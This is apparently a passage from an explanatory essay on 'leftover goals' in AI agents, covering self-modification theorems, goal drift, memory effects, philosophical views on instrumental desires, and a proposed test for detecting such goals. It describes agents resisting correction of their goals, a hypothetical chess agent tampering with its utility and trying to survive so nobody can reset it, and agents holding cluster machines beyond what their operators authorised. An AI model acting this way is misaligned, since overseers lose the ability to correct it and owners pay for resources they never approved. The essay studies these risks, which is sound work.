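To see the difference, let γ be 0.9, so the most an agent can earn in total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose working on the simulation earns 0.8 per step and idling earns 0.1. The agent is about to work for one more step and can also swap its goal for one that gives every situation a utility of 1. With that goal it would have no reason to do anything, so suppose it would then idle.

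| Agent | Its rating of keeping the goal | Its rating of swapping the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.7 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that earns rewards for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program would type the command and stop trying to win. In the worst case, it would then try only to survive, so that nobody could change the setting back. A realistic program would leave the command alone because it predicts that its later self would lose games.

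Their main theorem is about realistic agents. If such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it will choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original goals. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the current version chooses perfectly and is considering a successor that would act worse after some particular observation.
2. The agent gives every possible observation at least some probability, so this flaw lowers the expected utility of choosing that successor, if only slightly.
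3. Keeping the current program has no such flaw and therefore scores higher.
4. A perfect chooser never takes the lower-scoring option, so the next version must also choose perfectly, and so must the one after it.

The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as the new version chooses equally well. The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a successor might contain bad instructions for situations that will never arise. The theorem also does not rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports who won.

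This kind of predictability has a drawback. A realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal. If they built it to learn its goals gradually from people, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

Three of the theorem's assumptions matter for leftover goals. The original agent bases its choices on its complete history, so it starts with a perfect record of why it did everything. It also knows how each change it makes to itself will affect its later choices, while a real agent can only estimate this because it cannot hold a full copy of itself. Finally, the world cannot react to these changes, which rules out the blackmail case.

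Suppose that the agent on the cluster deletes old notes to save space, and one of them records what the machines are for. Deleting that note changes how a later version of the agent will respond if the group cancels the simulation. A realistic agent would count this change as a reason to keep the note. An ignorant agent would see no drawback to deleting it, because it assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now. Everitt and colleagues warn that ignorant agents may damage themselves by accident, and an agent can easily do so by losing the reason for a goal, without ever considering whether to change the goal itself.

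### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for a different reason. They deny that an agent has to preserve its goals to be rational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Suppose that on 5 March the agent on the cluster deletes its goal of finishing the simulation. Until then, it did everything the goal required. Afterwards, it does nothing for the simulation because it no longer has that goal. On this view, it never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

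An obvious reply is that the agent makes a mistake when it deletes the goal. On 5 March it still wants the simulation finished and can see that this will not happen if it drops the goal, so keeping the goal is a necessary means, just like keeping the machines. Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is unlike other means, because an agent that gives it up can fail only at something it no longer wants. If the agent gave away the machines instead, it would still want the simulation finished and would fail to finish it.

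Critics respond that the mistake is failing to take the means to one's goal, whether or not a failure follows. A carpenter who wants to build a table tomorrow but throws away her tools tonight is irrational tonight, even if she will wake up with no interest in tables.

Some of this disagreement is about what a goal is. For many AI researchers, having a goal means having a mechanism that selects whatever actions the agent expects to bring about some outcome. Such an agent will normally avoid removing the mechanism, because removing it would make the outcome less likely. Southan and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a goal is an end that the agent intends to bring about. An agent could have a goal in this sense without caring whether it still has the goal tomorrow.

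The critics seem right about agents that plan ahead and rate the future by their present goals. But the timing problem shows that the third premise of the argument describes one way of building an agent and does not follow from rationality alone. Southan and colleagues do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. Their argument also does not affect the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues define those agents as judging the future by their present goals. To predict a system, an observer therefore needs to know how it makes its choices.

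### When the agent makes mistakes

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model and asked what happens when the agent does not. They studied one kind of agent that chooses imperfectly and three kinds that choose perfectly based on mistaken knowledge.

An agent with imperfect choices falls short of the best possible total by at most some small amount ε. If it cannot modify itself, it stays within ε of the best at every step. If it can, its possible loss from step t onwards is

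ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

The growth comes from discounting. An agent that multiplies the value of each successive step by 0.9 gives a loss at step 50 only about 0.6% of its full weight today. It might accept a successor that will do badly at step 50, because the discounted loss is smaller than ε. When step 50 arrives, the loss counts in full. Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration.

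If an agent's knowledge is mistaken, the most it can lose does not grow as it rewrites itself. When its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Similar fixed limits apply if its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong or it uses the wrong discount factor. The agent perfectly protects its slightly wrong goals, so they never get worse.

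The table shows the largest possible loss when γ is 0.9 and each ε is 0.01. For beliefs, this means the agent's probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01. The most any agent can lose is 10.

| Step | Imperfect choices | Wrong utility function | Wrong beliefs about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 and later | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

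If γ is 0.99 instead, the most an agent can lose is 100, and the limit for imperfect choices reaches that after 918 steps. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real agents will do this badly. But they prove that an agent's losses can come close to the limit for imperfect choices, so showing that the agent's errors are small is not enough to rule out the worst case.

Ignorance seems to do little harm in the two right-hand columns, but it is ignorance of things other than the agent's own goals. An agent with the wrong utility function is mistaken about what *people* want, yet it applies its own utility function without trouble and passes it on to its successors without error. No agent in the model has to find out what its own goals are, so the result does not cover an agent that doesn't know them.

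An agent like that could perform worse than the table suggests. Suppose an agent that cannot fully report its own preferences, like Atkinson and colleagues' model early in its training, writes its successor's goals from its own report. The successor will pursue the reported goals, then describe them imperfectly to the next version.

The limit for a wrong utility function gives a rough estimate of the damage. If each description is off by up to 0.01 per step, the goals after n rewrites can be off by up to 0.01n per step. With γ at 0.9, the possible loss is then 2 × 0.01n / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2n, which reaches the maximum of 10 after 50 rewrites. This assumes that all the errors are in the same direction, which is unlikely if they are random but quite possible if the agent always describes its goals as better than they are.

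Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that understood its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this understanding would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

### How lost reasons add up

The theorems treat an agent's goals as a single utility function, but an agent with many child goals can also become unpredictable one goal at a time. Suppose the agent on the cluster has 40 child goals, each with a note linking it to its parent goal. If each link has a 2% chance of getting lost when the agent rewrites its memory file, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

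A goal that has lost its link becomes a leftover goal only when its reason no longer holds. The 55% is also the chance of at least one leftover goal if every parent goal eventually ends (as jobs on a cluster do), no other goal takes over as the reason for the child goal, and the agent never drops a goal that has lost its link. If only a quarter of the parent goals end, the chance that any given child goal becomes a leftover goal falls to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leftover goal falls to 18%.

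The calculation also assumes that the agent loses each link independently. If all 40 links are in one file that survives or disappears as a whole, the chance of losing any is only 2%, but the agent would lose them all. If it never loses two at once, the chance of losing one is 80%. On average it loses 0.8 links in each case.

After ten such rewrites, each link has an 18% chance of being gone, and the agent will have lost about seven of the 40. An observer who knows the rate can predict that number but not which goals are affected, and there are more than 18 million possible sets of seven. So even an observer who knows the agent's final goals perfectly may be unable to predict whether it will release the 200 machines when the group cancels the simulation.

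The 2% figure is invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents lose the reasons for their goals when they rewrite their memory. Rules differ from reasons, but if agents lose reasons anywhere near as often as the summaries in Salle and colleagues' experiment lost rules, 2% is far too low.

Agents can also repair themselves, for example by rereading their original instructions. Let D be the distance between an agent's current goals and its original ones. Suppose that each change to the agent adds a disturbance c, and that the repair before the next change leaves a fraction ρ of the drift so far. Then

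new D = ρ × old D + c

If the agent starts with no drift, D after n changes is c(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹). When ρ is below 1, D never exceeds c / (1 − ρ). When ρ is 1, there is no repair, and D grows by c with each change. The table shows D when c is 1.

| Changes so far | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 19.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1,000 |

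Even poor repair limits how far an agent drifts. An agent that removes only 5% of its drift between changes ends up at most 20 units from its original goals, while an agent with no repair keeps moving further away. A known limit on drift is nearly as useful to an observer as goals that never change.

The formula makes drift look more orderly than it probably is. It treats the distance between goals as a single number, although there is no agreed way to measure it. It also keeps c and ρ constant and assumes that all disturbances push in the same direction. If their directions were random, drift without repair would grow more slowly, reaching about 10 units after 100 changes instead of 100 units. Finally, the formula assumes that the agent can remove the same share of every kind of drift. The agent may be unable to repair a goal that has lost its link, since it has nothing to check the goal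 against, and ρ would then be 1 for that goal however well the agent repairs the others.

### Goals that repair themselves

*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a more general version of this result. Goertzel imagines deleting the sentence that states an agent's goal. If the goal was only a line in a prompt, it is gone. But if the agent's memories and habits also express the goal, its ordinary thinking may rebuild it, much as an honest person would stay honest without a written rule. Goertzel says that an agent "possesses" a goal when it can rebuild it in this way and the rebuilt goal controls its behaviour again.

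He uses a single number to measure how far the agent is from securely possessing its goal. Damage and deliberate changes raise the number, and repair lowers it. If repair always lowers it by more than the next round of changes and damage raises it, total drift stays under a fixed limit, no matter how many changes the agent makes. Otherwise, the agent can lose its values entirely in a finite number of steps, even though each step looks harmless by itself.

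The formula with c and ρ covers only the special case in which repair removes a fixed share of the drift. If repair instead removes a fixed amount, the loss Goertzel warns about is easy to reproduce. An agent that adds 1 unit of drift with each change and can repair only 0.8 accumulates 0.2 units per change, or 20 units after 100 changes.

Goertzel also explains why vetting deliberate changes is not enough. An agent that vets every proposed change but cannot repair itself will slowly lose its values through forgetting and corrupted data. Vetting is still necessary, because without it even an agent that repairs itself well can lose all its values at once through a single change that is too big. In the formula, vetting limits c and repair lowers ρ. Each change can also be larger if the agent has more time for repair between changes.

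He worked out the mathematics with help from Anthropic's Claude and from his own agents, which run on a system called OmegaClaw. His essay gives the results in words and reports no measurements. He proposes damaging copies of an agent in controlled ways and timing their recovery, but he had not yet done this for any goal. Until someone runs these tests, the result shows which quantities would make an agent predictable, but not whether any existing agent has them.

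A reader of the essay raised the more basic objection that the dial registers any movement away from the agent's current goal, whether it is damage or a justified change of mind. An agent that possesses a goal deeply might therefore treat a correction as damage and undo it.

That is a serious problem for leftover goals. Suppose the group cancels the simulation and deletes "keep 200 machines reserved" from the agent's list. The agent remembers protecting those machines many times, so its repair process rebuilds the goal. By Goertzel's measure the agent has recovered well, but it is holding machines that nobody needs. Repair would help here only if the agent also restored the reason for each goal, and dropped the goal when it found that the reason no longer held.

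### Restoring the description but not the behaviour

One small experiment tested whether undoing a visible change to an agent also undoes its effects. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the parts of an agent that people can most easily inspect and restore, such as its self-description file, are often not the parts that matter most. By the time someone restores the file, the agent may have stored memories that preserve the changed behaviour, an effect Tallam compares to a ratchet.

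The experiment used the model gpt-4.1-mini, and went as follows:

1. Tallam gave the agent a self-description that called it careful, thorough and open about uncertainty.
2. Tallam replaced this with a description that called it concise, decisive and sparing with caveats.
3. Simulated users told the agent several times that they valued speed over completeness, and the agent decided what to store in its memory.
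4. Tallam restored the careful description and left the memories in place.

The agent then gave advice on five difficult cases, such as whether to install a security patch on incomplete evidence and what to do about a suspicious payment. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on how decisive its style was and on how well it fitted the description the agent had at the time.

| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
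|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description left 68% of the change in place, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. Predictions of the agent's behaviour based on its description would have been right in the first three conditions and wrong in the last. Restoring the description again would not help, because it already contains the right text. Any change the memories preserve will remain until somebody changes the memories too.

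This is thin evidence for the size of the effect. The averages are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each of the five cases were scored only once, and Tallam gives no margins of error. The judging model could also see which description was active when it scored the style. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary and does not claim that other agents would show the same ratio.

The result is harder to interpret because Tallam did not test an agent that had the careful description throughout and heard the same users ask for speed. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, because it remembered what its users wanted. If so, the 5.4 would mostly reflect those requests and be weak evidence of any effect from the earlier description.

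For the same reason, the experiment does not show a leftover goal. An agent that remembers its users' preference for quick answers still has a reason to give them. To test for a leftover goal, Tallam would have had to tell the agent that these users had left or changed their minds, while leaving its memories of answering quickly intact. The experiment is still a useful warning about prediction, since two agents with the same model and the same description can behave quite differently.

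### When an agent learns what its goals are

In the cases discussed so far, agents become unpredictable because they know too little about themselves. Learning more could also change their goals, and do so more suddenly. Tegmark (2014) points out in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that a self-improving agent has incentives both to keep its goals and to understand the world better, and that these can conflict.

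His example is an AI system whose designers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and finds that souls don't exist. Its final goal now refers to nothing, and we can't use the argument for goal preservation to predict what it will do next. Everitt and colleagues assume this problem away by defining utility over an agent's actions and observations, so the agent can't discover that its goal refers to nothing.

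If the system goes on promoting church attendance, it has a leftover goal. If it stops, something it learned has abruptly ended years of steady behaviour, and an observer who had watched it throughout would have had no warning. Herd and colleagues' diamond-maximising machine has less of a problem, since it could probably find a new definition of a diamond.

Tegmark also worries about what an agent will do when it understands itself. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them desires for things like sex and sweet food. Once people understood this, they started using contraceptives and eating artificial sweeteners. Tegmark suggests an AI system might come to see its designers' goal the way people see the goal of spreading their genes, and look for loopholes.

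The comparison threatens the goal-preservation argument less than it appears to. Most people who use contraceptives never had a goal of spreading their genes, so they have not given it up, and they have kept the desires they did have. An AI system that did the same would show that its designers had trained it to want something other than what they intended, like the network that learned to collect keys. Its goals would not have changed, but its behaviour might change suddenly when it discovered a better way to achieve them, which would still surprise an observer who had been wrong about its goals from the start.

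Something similar could happen without a great discovery. An agent that works on long projects has to check from time to time whether each subgoal still serves its parent goal, and there is no obvious point at which to stop checking. After tracing the reservation to the simulation, and the simulation to an instruction from the group, it might ask why it follows instructions. Its training probably didn't give it an explicit answer. It might conclude that it wants to follow instructions for their own sake, or that it had really been working for the group's success, or for approval. These conclusions would fit its past behaviour equally well but could lead to very different behaviour in future.

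An agent without lasting memory would lose such a conclusion at the end of the conversation. But if it can save the conclusion, that one episode could affect everything it does afterwards. It would also have a reason to make the conclusion permanent, because its goals compete for the same time and machines. Once it notices this, it may rank its goals and try to stop later versions of itself from changing the ranking. This argument is plausible, but there is little controlled evidence on whether current models would do this.

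Suppose the agent on the cluster has rewritten its memory ten times, has lost the reasons for seven of its 40 child goals, and then goes through the whole list. It might drop all seven and release the 200 machines overnight. The group would probably welcome this, although they could not have predicted when it would happen. Or it might invent a reason for each goal, as people do when asked to explain a choice, or decide that it wants some of them for their own sake. From then on it would know its goals and judge every change by them, as Omohundro's argument requires, so it would keep the list, including any mistakes it had made in writing it.

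## Is keeping such a goal always a mistake?

Several researchers argue that agents do well to keep some goals after the original reason for them has gone. Dropping the leftover goal seems obviously right in the case of the reserved machines, which do nothing for anybody while they sit idle.

### Why a goal might be worth keeping

John Stuart Mill thought it ordinary for a means to become an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he gave the example of money, noting that the desire to own it can grow even as the desire to spend it fades. He said much the same of power, fame and virtue, and held that such things become part of what a person counts as happiness. He judged these desires by their effect on other people, and thought that loving money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, while loving virtue for its own sake makes a person a blessing to them.

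Wang defends the same process in machines, partly because the agent may need a goal again. In *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he adds that an agent with limited knowledge cannot tell whether a child goal is still useful just by checking whether its parent goal is active.

This can justify holding the reserved machines only if a forecasting job is likely enough and machines are hard enough to get at short notice. Holding them for three weeks costs 20, and a forecasting job would gain 40 from them. If the agent could not get machines at short notice, holding them would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such a job was above 20/40, or one half. If it could get them at short notice half the time, holding them would at best break even.

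An agent that kept the machines because of this calculation would have a new reason for keeping them. Wang's agent keeps goals by default instead of making the calculation for each one, because checking them takes a lot of resources. Some of those goals will turn out to be useless. His argument supports the default even if many of the goals it preserves are mistakes.

Wang also considers a rule that a system may derive only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones. Such a system would do only what its users literally asked, like a conventional program. He concludes that banning goal alienation "means to ban intelligence all together". He credits alienation with people's love of art, music and games, and with the success of many scientists and athletes who enjoy their work for its own sake.

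But the rule he rejects restricts which goals a system can adopt, whereas leftover goals come from failing to drop goals it already has. A system could adopt a goal on a hunch and still reconsider it after learning that the parent goal was gone. Reconsidering would take time and the system would sometimes decide wrongly, but it could still be intelligent.

Herd and colleagues defend persistence because it protects an agent's values when its picture of the world changes, as when a believer loses her faith but still helps the poor. They describe an agent that first tries to make people happy in conventional ways, then decides that forcing heroin on them would work better. If the agent had also come to value people's health and freedom for their own sake, those values would count against the plan. Herd and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Richard Loosemore, in which a great many concepts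 carry motivational value, so reinterpreting any one of them barely changes the agent's overall motivation.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the same flexibility leads people to pursue wealth, redecorate and collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. They leave open whether this risk is better than the dangers of hard-wired goals. Their argument explains why spread-out values last, but offers little guidance on which values deserve to last. An agent that came to value its reservation for its own sake would hold on to that value just as firmly.

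People also seem to benefit from being stubborn about goals they have only just chosen. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) describe a study in which participants chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Adults and children who learned this after choosing tended to stick with their choice. They had not yet invested anything in it, so a reluctance to waste past effort cannot explain their persistence.

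Holton and colleagues suggest that stubbornness saves effort, because someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other recipe. It also helps her keep to the plan when she passes a takeaway that evening. And a concrete goal can motivate people when their real reasons are too abstract to guide each move. In an example they take from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people play a sport such as football for exercise and company, but want to win once the game has started. A player can work out what to do next far more easily by trying to score than by thinking about her health.

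Saving effort and resisting temptation are reasons to ignore rival goals, which is different from ignoring that the reason for the current goal is gone. In a 2024 experiment by Holton and others, people working towards a goal gave less and less attention to the value of the alternatives, but they still responded when their current goal lost value. An agent that behaved the same way would turn down other jobs while the simulation was still on, then release the machines when the group cancelled it.

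Sidgwick's football player is closer to having a leftover goal. She may keep trying to win after the game has stopped being healthy or fun. Holton and colleagues accept that this can happen, so their account explains how a useful habit of mind can produce leftover goals, but it does not show that the goals themselves are useful.

### Does giving up the end mean giving up the means?

Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, says that a rational person who gives up an end must also give up any means she wanted only for that end. For example, if Jane is fully rational and wants to exercise only for her health, she will stop wanting to exercise when she stops caring about her health or learns that exercise does not help.

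Cox builds on the work of Michael Smith, who holds that Jane's desire to exercise is nothing more than her desire for health together with her belief that exercise helps. On this view, the desire to exercise cannot outlast either one. Cox prefers this to the view that the desire for health and the belief cause a separate desire to exercise. A separate desire could still depend on its causes, as a light depends on its switch, but we would expect the connection to fail now and then. Such failures would produce "stray instrumental desires", and Cox writes that none have been observed.

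That claim is hard to square with Adams's well-practised rats, which kept pressing the lever after he had spoiled the pellets. Cox could reply that the rats were acting from habit and that Allport's banker now wants the sea for its own sake, so neither has a merely instrumental desire. But if every desire that survives is classed as something else, the absence of stray instrumental desires does little to settle whether the surviving ones should be given up.

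Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, offers an argument for keeping such goals. He holds that what matters is how a desire relates to a person's other current desires and beliefs, whatever caused it. He imagines someone who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She first wanted to do so as a means to a drink, but her desire is now *basic*, meaning that no other desire motivates it.

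No basic desire has a further reason behind it. Most people can't give a reason for wanting to avoid pain, so Hubin doesn't think a desire is irrational merely because it lacks one. He argues that even someone who simply wants to hold a saucer of mud has a reason to hold it. We can still criticise such a desire for its effects, for example if it gets in the way of other things the person wants more.

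Hubin and Cox agree that someone who wants a thing only as a means should stop wanting it on learning that it won't serve her end. Hubin's example is an investor who wants shares in Megamotors only because she expects them to make money, and who should lose that desire when she learns that the shares are about to crash. It therefore matters whether an agent with a leftover goal now wants the thing for its own sake. If a nightly script keeps renewing the reservation and the agent does not care about the machines, neither argument gives the agent a reason to leave the script running. If the agent now wants the machines for themselves, Hubin's argument gives it some reason to keep them. He cautions in a note that fleeting desires may not give a person reasons if nothing she really values supports them.

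The usual rule about means and ends does not settle whether keeping such a goal is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are incoherent if they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they intend some means, and do not intend that means. An agent that has dropped the simulation and kept the machines doesn't break this rule, because it no longer intends the end.

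A reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. If the agent has a reason to run the simulation, it has a reason to reserve the machines. Cancelling the simulation removes that reason but does not in itself create a reason to release them. The reason to release them comes from their cost and from what else the agent could do with the money. The same entry describes a man who cares most about his health but intends, out of habit, to smoke, and therefore intends to light up. Those two intentions fit each other but not the rest of what he wants. Similarly, an agent that renews its reservation every night can have intentions that fit each other but not its other goals.

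The agent could also make its goals fit together by inventing a new purpose for the machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a similar problem. Someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become coherent by intending the means, giving up the end, or no longer believing the means is necessary. Dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two options. The same objection applies to an agent that decides the machines are a buffer for busy periods just to have a reason to keep them.

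### The designer's complaint

The group that runs the cluster has a complaint whether or not the agent is rational. The group asked for a simulation and let the agent decide how to run it, but never chose the goal of keeping 200 machines reserved. The agent's permission to hold the machines therefore ended when the group cancelled the simulation.

The group did not choose the agent's other child goals either, and would not want to, since choosing means is part of the agent's job. This goal is a problem because it influences the agent's behavior without serving anything the group asked for. If the agent has also come to treat it as a final goal, Omohundro's argument implies that the agent will resist attempts to remove it.

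Wang also recognizes that giving a system benign original goals, such as Asimov's laws of robotics, does not ensure that the goals it derives from them will be benign. Those derived goals also depend on what the system comes to believe, so he thinks that controlling a system means controlling its experience as well as its original goals. But he rejects the conclusion that AI systems will inevitably get out of control.

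Even if a leftover goal does some good, that does not fully answer the complaint, because an agent that spends the group's money on a worthy cause still spends it without permission.

### Three standards

These arguments use three different standards. Cox and Hubin ask whether keeping a goal is rational given the agent's own goals and beliefs. Mill's comparison of money and virtue, and much of what Wang and Herd and colleagues say, are about whether the goal has good effects. The designer asks whether the people responsible for the system have authorised the goal.

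The standards conflict most clearly over a safety habit. Suppose the agent copies its results to a second disk before every restart, because restarting sometimes wrecked the old disks. The group installs disks without this fault and tells the agent, but it keeps copying. The copies also protect the results from power cuts, which the agent does not know happen. Making each copy uses 0.5 units of value. Without it, there would be a 2% chance at each restart that a power cut destroyed results worth 50 units, so each copy saves 1 unit on average, and the habit is worth keeping even though the original reason for it is gone.

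| Goal | By the agent's own lights | By its effects | By authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the machines reserved | Drop, unless the agent now wants them for themselves more than it minds the cost | Drop, since they cost money and others could use them | Drop, since permission ended with the simulation |
| Helping the poor after losing one's faith | Keep, if she now values it for itself | Keep | Does not apply, since nobody is in charge of her values |
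| Copying results before each restart | Drop, since the agent sees a cost of 0.5 and no benefit | Keep, since each copy saves 1 and costs 0.5 | Depends on what the group asked for |

Judging goals by the agent's own values and beliefs is most lenient toward the agents that have drifted furthest. An agent that holds the machines only because of a forgotten script should let them go, but one that has come to treasure them may have a reason to keep them. This makes it a poor standard for deciding whether an AI system's goals are safe, even if it is the right one for deciding whether the system is rational. Applying it would also lead the agent to drop the safety habit, since the agent doesn't know what the habit is good for.

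Judging a goal by whether its effects are good gives the answers most people would probably want in all three cases, but the agent often does not know the effects. Wang's case for keeping goals by default is strongest here, because an agent that dropped every goal it could not justify would stop copying its results. But the agent may be unaware of harms as well as benefits. If it holds the machines just in case, it may not know who is waiting for them. People also disagree about which effects are good, and an agent that decides this for itself can keep any goal it approves of.

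If authorisation is the standard, even a beneficial goal should be removed when it goes beyond what the responsible people asked for. Suppose a church has a software agent send food parcels to poor families as part of a mission. The church closes the mission, and the agent keeps ordering parcels. The agent may do as much good as the woman who lost her faith, but she gives her own time and money, while the agent spends the church's money. One can admire her and still want the agent to stop until the church decides what to do.

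This standard lets the agent ask about a doubtful goal instead of deleting it. If the group had wanted copies only because of the faulty disks, asking whether to stop would give somebody the chance to mention the power cuts. And if the group had made copying a standing rule, an agent that stopped because it saw no point in the rule would be acting without permission.

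## How could such a goal be detected?

While the parent goal is in force, an agent may show no sign of a leftover goal. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may prefer ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. An AI assistant that sees only her choice can't tell whether it should cook more vegetables, as in the first case, or look for a healthier ice cream, as in the second.

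### Why ordinary behaviour is not enough

The cluster has the same problem. Suppose another program runs the simulation, and the agent only looks after the reservation. One agent wants the machines purely for the simulation, so the reservation is worth 60 to it, as in the first example (80 for its help with the simulation, minus a cost of 20). A second agent has come to want the machines for their own sake and values holding them at 80, so the reservation is also worth 60 to it. Both agents keep the machines until the cost passes 80, so an observer could not tell them apart by changing the price. But if the group cancels the simulation, the reservation's value falls to −20 for the first agent and stays at 60 for the second.

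Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goals from its actions, have shown that the problem is general. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an observer cannot identify an expert's reward by watching it in one environment, but can by watching two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or one expert whose environment changes over time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose environments that distinguish between the goals that still fit the agent's behaviour. Such proofs assume idealised agents that pursue the same reward in every environment. An agent that acts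 on cached values may not, so changing its environment is necessary, but the results may still mislead.

The useful change for detecting a leftover goal is one that removes the agent's reason for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention using such a change. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer need its action once something else guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would stop if they were going to grow anyway.

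In one test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". Once the user had said "monkey", GPT-4 moved on to "banana". At least in that conversation, it dropped the child goal of getting the user to say "monkey" as soon as that goal had served its purpose.

### The removal test

The *removal test* takes away the parent goal and checks whether the child goal still steers behaviour. It resembles the experiments in which Adams and Dickinson spoiled a rat's reward, except that the experimenter removes a goal. To run it on the cluster, researchers would need three sets of runs:

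1. The group asks for the simulation, and it stays on throughout.
2. The group asks for the simulation and later cancels it. The agent confirms that it has read the message.
3. Nobody ever mentions a simulation. The agent takes over a cluster on which 200 machines are already reserved in its name.

Three days after the cancellation, or at the same point in the other runs, the researchers count how many agents still hold the machines. These figures are invented:

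| Runs | Reservation kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation stays on | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Simulation cancelled | 18 of 50 | 36% |
| Never any simulation | 3 of 50 | 6% |

The leftover effect is 36% − 6% = 30 percentage points. Without the third set, the researchers would have overestimated it at 36 points, because some agents keep any reservation they find. The first set confirms that the simulation matters to the agent. Having it raises the share of agents that keep the reservation from 6% to 92%, and about a third of that 86-point increase remains after the cancellation.

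No single run can show that an agent has a leftover goal. About three of the 18 agents would probably have kept the machines anyway, and nobody can tell which three. With 50 runs in each set, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 45 points. Weak leftover goals are much harder to detect, and the researchers would need about 480 runs in each set to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 5 points.

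The closest real experiment has the first and third sets but not the second. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small maps. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the map had a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

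The door was missing from the start, so the agent never had a reason to fetch the key on that map, and this isn't a leftover goal. The 17% is a baseline, like the 6% in the invented figures. If somebody removed the door halfway through a run and the agent still took the key 17% of the time, the leftover effect would be zero. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

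Another experiment removes a reason but has no such baseline. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), language models played a game in which they faced prospects such as oversight, shutdown and deletion. If a model responds to oversight only because it could hurt its later play, it should respond less in the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded almost as it had before, and another model became more sensitive to oversight. These responses might have carried over from earlier rounds, but the paper also suggests that training may have made the models directly averse to such things. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test models that had played only a single round.

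### False alarms

An agent may keep the machines for a second valid reason, such as a forecasting job. If that reason is unconnected with the simulation, it should also show up in the third set of runs. But the agent may have a reason that exists only because there was once a simulation. For example, it may expect the group to change its mind. The researchers can test for this by saying in the message that the decision is final, then seeing whether the effect shrinks.

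A short delay can also be reasonable. An agent loses about 1 unit for each day it holds the machines (20 units over 21 days). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the group will reverse its decision tomorrow, and getting the machines back would take 15 units. Waiting a day then saves an expected 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit lost. If the chance falls to 2% the day after, waiting another day saves only 0.3. This agent should hold the machines for one day and then let go, so a researcher who counted after six hours would wrongly conclude that it had a leftover goal. Researchers can avoid this error by working out how long a delay could be worthwhile and counting after that, preferably several times. If the share of agents still holding machines falls from 36% after three days to 6% after ten, the agents were slow to let go. If it stays at 36%, the goal is more likely to last.

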